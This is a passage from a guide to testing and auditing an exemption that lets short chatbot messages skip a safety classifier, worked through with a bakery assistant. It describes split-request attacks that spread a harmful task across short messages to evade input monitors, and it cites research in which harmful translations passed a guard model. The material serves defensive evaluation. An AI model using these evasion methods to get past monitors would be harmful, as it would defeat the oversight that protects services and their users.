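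The surrounding text can also change the result. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, asked models to translate 94 hateful passages. With Llama Guard 3 screening the input, GPT-5.2 produced no harmful translations when each passage arrived alone, but it produced them 75.5% of the time when each passage was placed among three harmless ones. Screening the same text in 300-word chunks reduced the rate to 3.2%.

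A guard model that takes its policy from a prompt can enforce a stand-in policy, such as a ban on revealing cake recipes, but a classifier trained only on weapons content can't. With that kind of classifier, the team can still use questions about cake to test which messages reach the check, but it needs specialists and real questions to test what the check catches.

### Count completed tasks

The result to compare is the number of harmful tasks completed. The number of flagged messages is a poor substitute, because exempt messages are never flagged and a flag may come after the customer already has the recipe. A check could also flag one of her six questions and still leave her with enough answers to bake the cake.

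Software can compare most of a recipe with the original, because a recipe is mostly ingredients, amounts and temperatures. Other tasks need a judge, and automatic judges make mistakes. The best ones that Chu and colleagues tried were right about 80% of the time on 600 replies that people had labelled. When the researchers later varied the length of the text and its mix of harmful and harmless content, the automatic labels became so unreliable that people had to label those replies. An exemption test also varies message length. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, recommends checking automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

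### Tell the testers the rule

Testers should know the exemption's exact limit, because a customer can discover it. Anthropic's published protocol is a useful model. Its testers received sample questions and the rubrics for grading them, which improved their submissions. The largest payments were $25,000 to $35,000, and the second version of the programme paid more for methods that worked on many questions.

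In that protocol, Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from testers whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else. The same filter would be a mistake here. Someone who has learned to stay inside an exemption may have a refusal rate of zero, so the filter would remove the most successful attackers.

If testers write every conversation to fit the exemption, they may do worse against the system without it than they could have, and the test will exaggerate the exemption's harm. If they write every conversation for the system without the exemption, the test will understate the harm. The bakery can instead give testers equal time against both versions, then replay every conversation on both. A task counts as completed on a version if any of the task's conversations succeeds there.

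### Include honest conversations of the same shape

The test also needs harmless conversations that roughly match the attacks in number of messages, message length and subject. The pastry student's six questions would work, as would six about a birthday order. If all the attacks used short questions and all the harmless conversations used long ones, a monitor could score well just by flagging short questions.

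These conversations should also be run under both settings. Comparing the results shows how many honest people avoid a false alarm because of the exemption, and whether a monitor becomes less accurate when it has to interpret a message like "and the oven?" without a separate score for it.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the testers try 300 independent tasks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. A rate of nearly 1% is therefore still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. When no trial succeeds, the upper limit on the rate at that confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no successes.

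The trials have to be independent. If the testers reworded 30 tasks ten times each, and all ten versions of a task tend to succeed or fail together, the effective number of trials is closer to 30 than 300, and the upper limit is about 10%.

Small samples also leave wide margins of error when there are some failures. The 17% miss rate for Claude Code's two-stage classifier came from 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be roughly 9% to 30%. Lu's *Estimating Instrument Performance* explains how to calculate such limits for measuring instruments, and the same methods can be used here.

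### Comparing the two runs

The two runs use the same tasks, so the team should compare them task by task. Suppose that out of 200 split tasks, testers complete 40 under both settings, 15 only with the exemption on, 5 only with it off, and 140 under neither. The success rates are 27.5% with the exemption on and 22.5% with it off.

Only the 20 tasks with different outcomes provide evidence about the exemption's effect. If it had no effect, each would be equally likely to go either way, and a fair coin lands heads 15 or more times in 20 tosses only about 2% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. This is a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues recommend for detecting whether a change has made a model worse. If the bakery treated the two runs as separate samples of 200, it would calculate a probability of about 12% and might dismiss a real effect.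 Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring the pairing in a typical comparison of models overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

Some outcomes will differ by chance. A model can give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding errors, even with random sampling switched off. Running the test twice with the exemption off will show how many task outcomes change by chance alone.

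Conversely, a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't prove that the exemption is safe. Suppose the bakery tests only 20 tasks, and the attacker succeeds at three of them only with the exemption on and at none only with it off. Chance alone would produce that split one time in eight, so the result isn't significant, but the best estimate is still that the exemption raises the attacker's success rate by 15 percentage points.

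*Comparing Instruments* (Yen, Leber and Pibida, 2020) describes a better way to show that two instruments perform alike. Before the test, the experimenter sets the largest difference that would not matter, then assumes the real difference is larger unless the data show otherwise. In one example, a radiation detector's readings after a shock must stay within 15% of those before it. An exemption needs only an upper limit on how much easier it makes attacks, because making them harder would not be a problem.

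The increase in risk equals the share of tasks that succeed only with the exemption on, minus the share that succeed only with it off. The increase can't be larger than the first share, so a simple and cautious method is to use the first share alone. With 300 independent tasks, the 95% upper limit on that share is 1.0% if no task succeeds only with the exemption on, 1.6% if one does, 2.1% if two do and 2.6% if three do. If the bakery will accept an increase of at most 2 percentage points, it can approve the exemption with one such task but not with two.

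### What to settle before release

No official standard covers this kind of test. The international guidance excludes tests of safeguards and of agents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, in January 2026, covers only automated benchmarks and says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The closest guidance is *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests AI models. It recommends five steps: stating what the safeguards must prevent, listing the safeguards, gathering evidence, planning regular reassessments, and then deciding whether all this is sufficient. None of them mentions exemptions, so a team has to adapt them.

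A release document for an exemption should contain:

- **A written reason.** It names the inputs, the check they skip and the checks that still read them.
- **The measured saving.** This comes from the shadow run, using the cost formula, and subtracts the cost of testing and auditing.
- **The highest extra risk the service will tolerate.** The team writes this down before it has any test results, or it will be tempted to choose a limit that the exemption passes.
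- **What happens on overflow or timeout.** If the token counter fails, or the monitor's record is full, the message goes through the normal check. If that check can't finish, the service holds the message.
- **A log entry for every skip.** The entry gives the account, conversation, time, length and version of the rule, and keeps exempt messages separate from failed checks and clean results. The team can then calculate coverage from the log.
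- **An owner.** This person can switch the exemption off at once, and preferably isn't the one whose budget benefits from it.
- **An expiry date.** On that date every message goes back through the check unless someone has repeated the test. A new main model, guard or threshold ends the exemption sooner, because the old results no longer apply.

Anthropic's experience supports having people repeat the test. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a team relying only on synthetic tests can end up with a system that fits a limited set of cases. They also recommend testing the complete system in each environment where it runs, because infrastructure bugs had worked as jailbreaks.

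### Auditing conversations instead of messages

After release, the bakery should screen a random sample of the exempt traffic, and its choice of sampling unit matters a lot. If it samples 5% of messages, it has a 26.5% chance of picking at least one of an attacker's six questions (1 − 0.95⁶). The reviewer would probably see a single question about butter and pass it. The chance of picking all six is about one in 64 million.

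If the bakery picks 5% of conversations instead, it reads about the same amount of text and gets all six questions in 5% of attacks. With ten attacks a month, it has a 40% chance of picking at least one complete attack in any given month and a 99.8% chance over a year. A service that keeps records by account should sample accounts instead, to catch attacks spread over several conversations.

An audit can miss rare attacks. If reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and find no attacks, up to 0.1% of conversations could still be attacks, or 1,000 in a service with a million conversations a month. The bakery can improve its chances of finding them by also reviewing the accounts with the most exempt messages. It should report those results separately, because these accounts don't represent ordinary traffic.

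Some warning signs need no reading at all:

- Messages gather just inside the limit. Suppose the limit is 20 tokens, and before release there were about as many messages of 19 or 20 tokens as of 21 or 22. If there are now twice as many, someone may be trimming messages to fit.
- The exempt share of traffic rises, so that the saving grows faster than the number of customers.
- An account sends the same message several times at different lengths, as a customer would when searching for the limit.
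- New accounts send only exempt messages, and stop just before the monitor is due to run.
- Timeouts or overflows come mostly from a few accounts.

Each sign can have an innocent cause. For example, a new button that sends "yes, please" would raise the exempt share overnight. The owner should read the conversations behind the numbers before blaming customers, and can suspend the exemption in the meantime, losing a few days' savings.

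### A complete decision

Suppose a bakery chain runs one assistant for all its shops. The assistant receives 100 million messages a month, and screening them costs $24,000 at AWS's August 2026 prices, assuming the same mix of lengths as in the earlier examples. A manager proposes that messages of up to 20 tokens, which make up 40% of the total, skip the input check.

The exemption would save $6,000 a month in fees. In a month-long shadow run, the check wrongly flags one short message in 20,000, or 2,000 messages in total. Each false alarm costs 50 cents, so avoiding them would save another $1,000 a month. Audits would cost $2,000 a month, and a $12,000 test every six months would add another $2,000 a month. The net saving would be $3,000 a month.

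The chain estimates that people make 500 attempts a month to get its recipes, and that each leak costs it $100. It accepts an increase of up to 2 percentage points in the success rate, which would mean ten more leaks and $1,000 in losses a month. A service protecting something deadly couldn't set its limit this way. To show that an exemption adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the success rate, it would need about 30,000 independent tasks with no extra successes.

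The team tests two versions of the exemption, one that also leaves exempt messages out of the record kept by the chain's existing account monitor and one that still sends them to the monitor. The testers know the limit and work on 300 invented recipes.

| Result | No exemption | Hidden from the monitor | Kept for the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit tasks completed, of 300 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Split tasks completed, of 300 | 24 | 261 | 24 |
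| Split tasks completed only with the exemption | | 239 | 1 |
| Split tasks completed only without it | | 2 | 1 |
| Honest conversations blocked, of 1,000 | 17 | 3 | 16 |

The first version raises the success rate of split attacks from 8% to 87%, and the chain rejects it. A test using only unsplit requests would have passed it, because those requests were too long to qualify for the exemption. The first version would also have looked like an improvement, because it blocked the fewest honest customers.

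In the second version, one task succeeded only with the exemption on. The upper limit on the extra risk is therefore 1.6 percentage points, below the 2 points the chain had agreed to tolerate. Even at that limit, the chain would have eight more leaks a month, costing $800 and leaving a net saving of $2,200.

The team then compares this with the cascade priced earlier, which puts Jev in front of the present check and would cost about $5,000 a month instead of $24,000. With the cascade running, exempting short messages would save only about $1,600 more a month in fees and at most $1,000 in false alarms. Together, these savings are less than the $4,000 a month that audits and tests would cost.

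The chain approves the second version for six months while it tests the cascade on its own messages. The head of security owns the exemption, which ends early if the cascade goes live before the six months are up.
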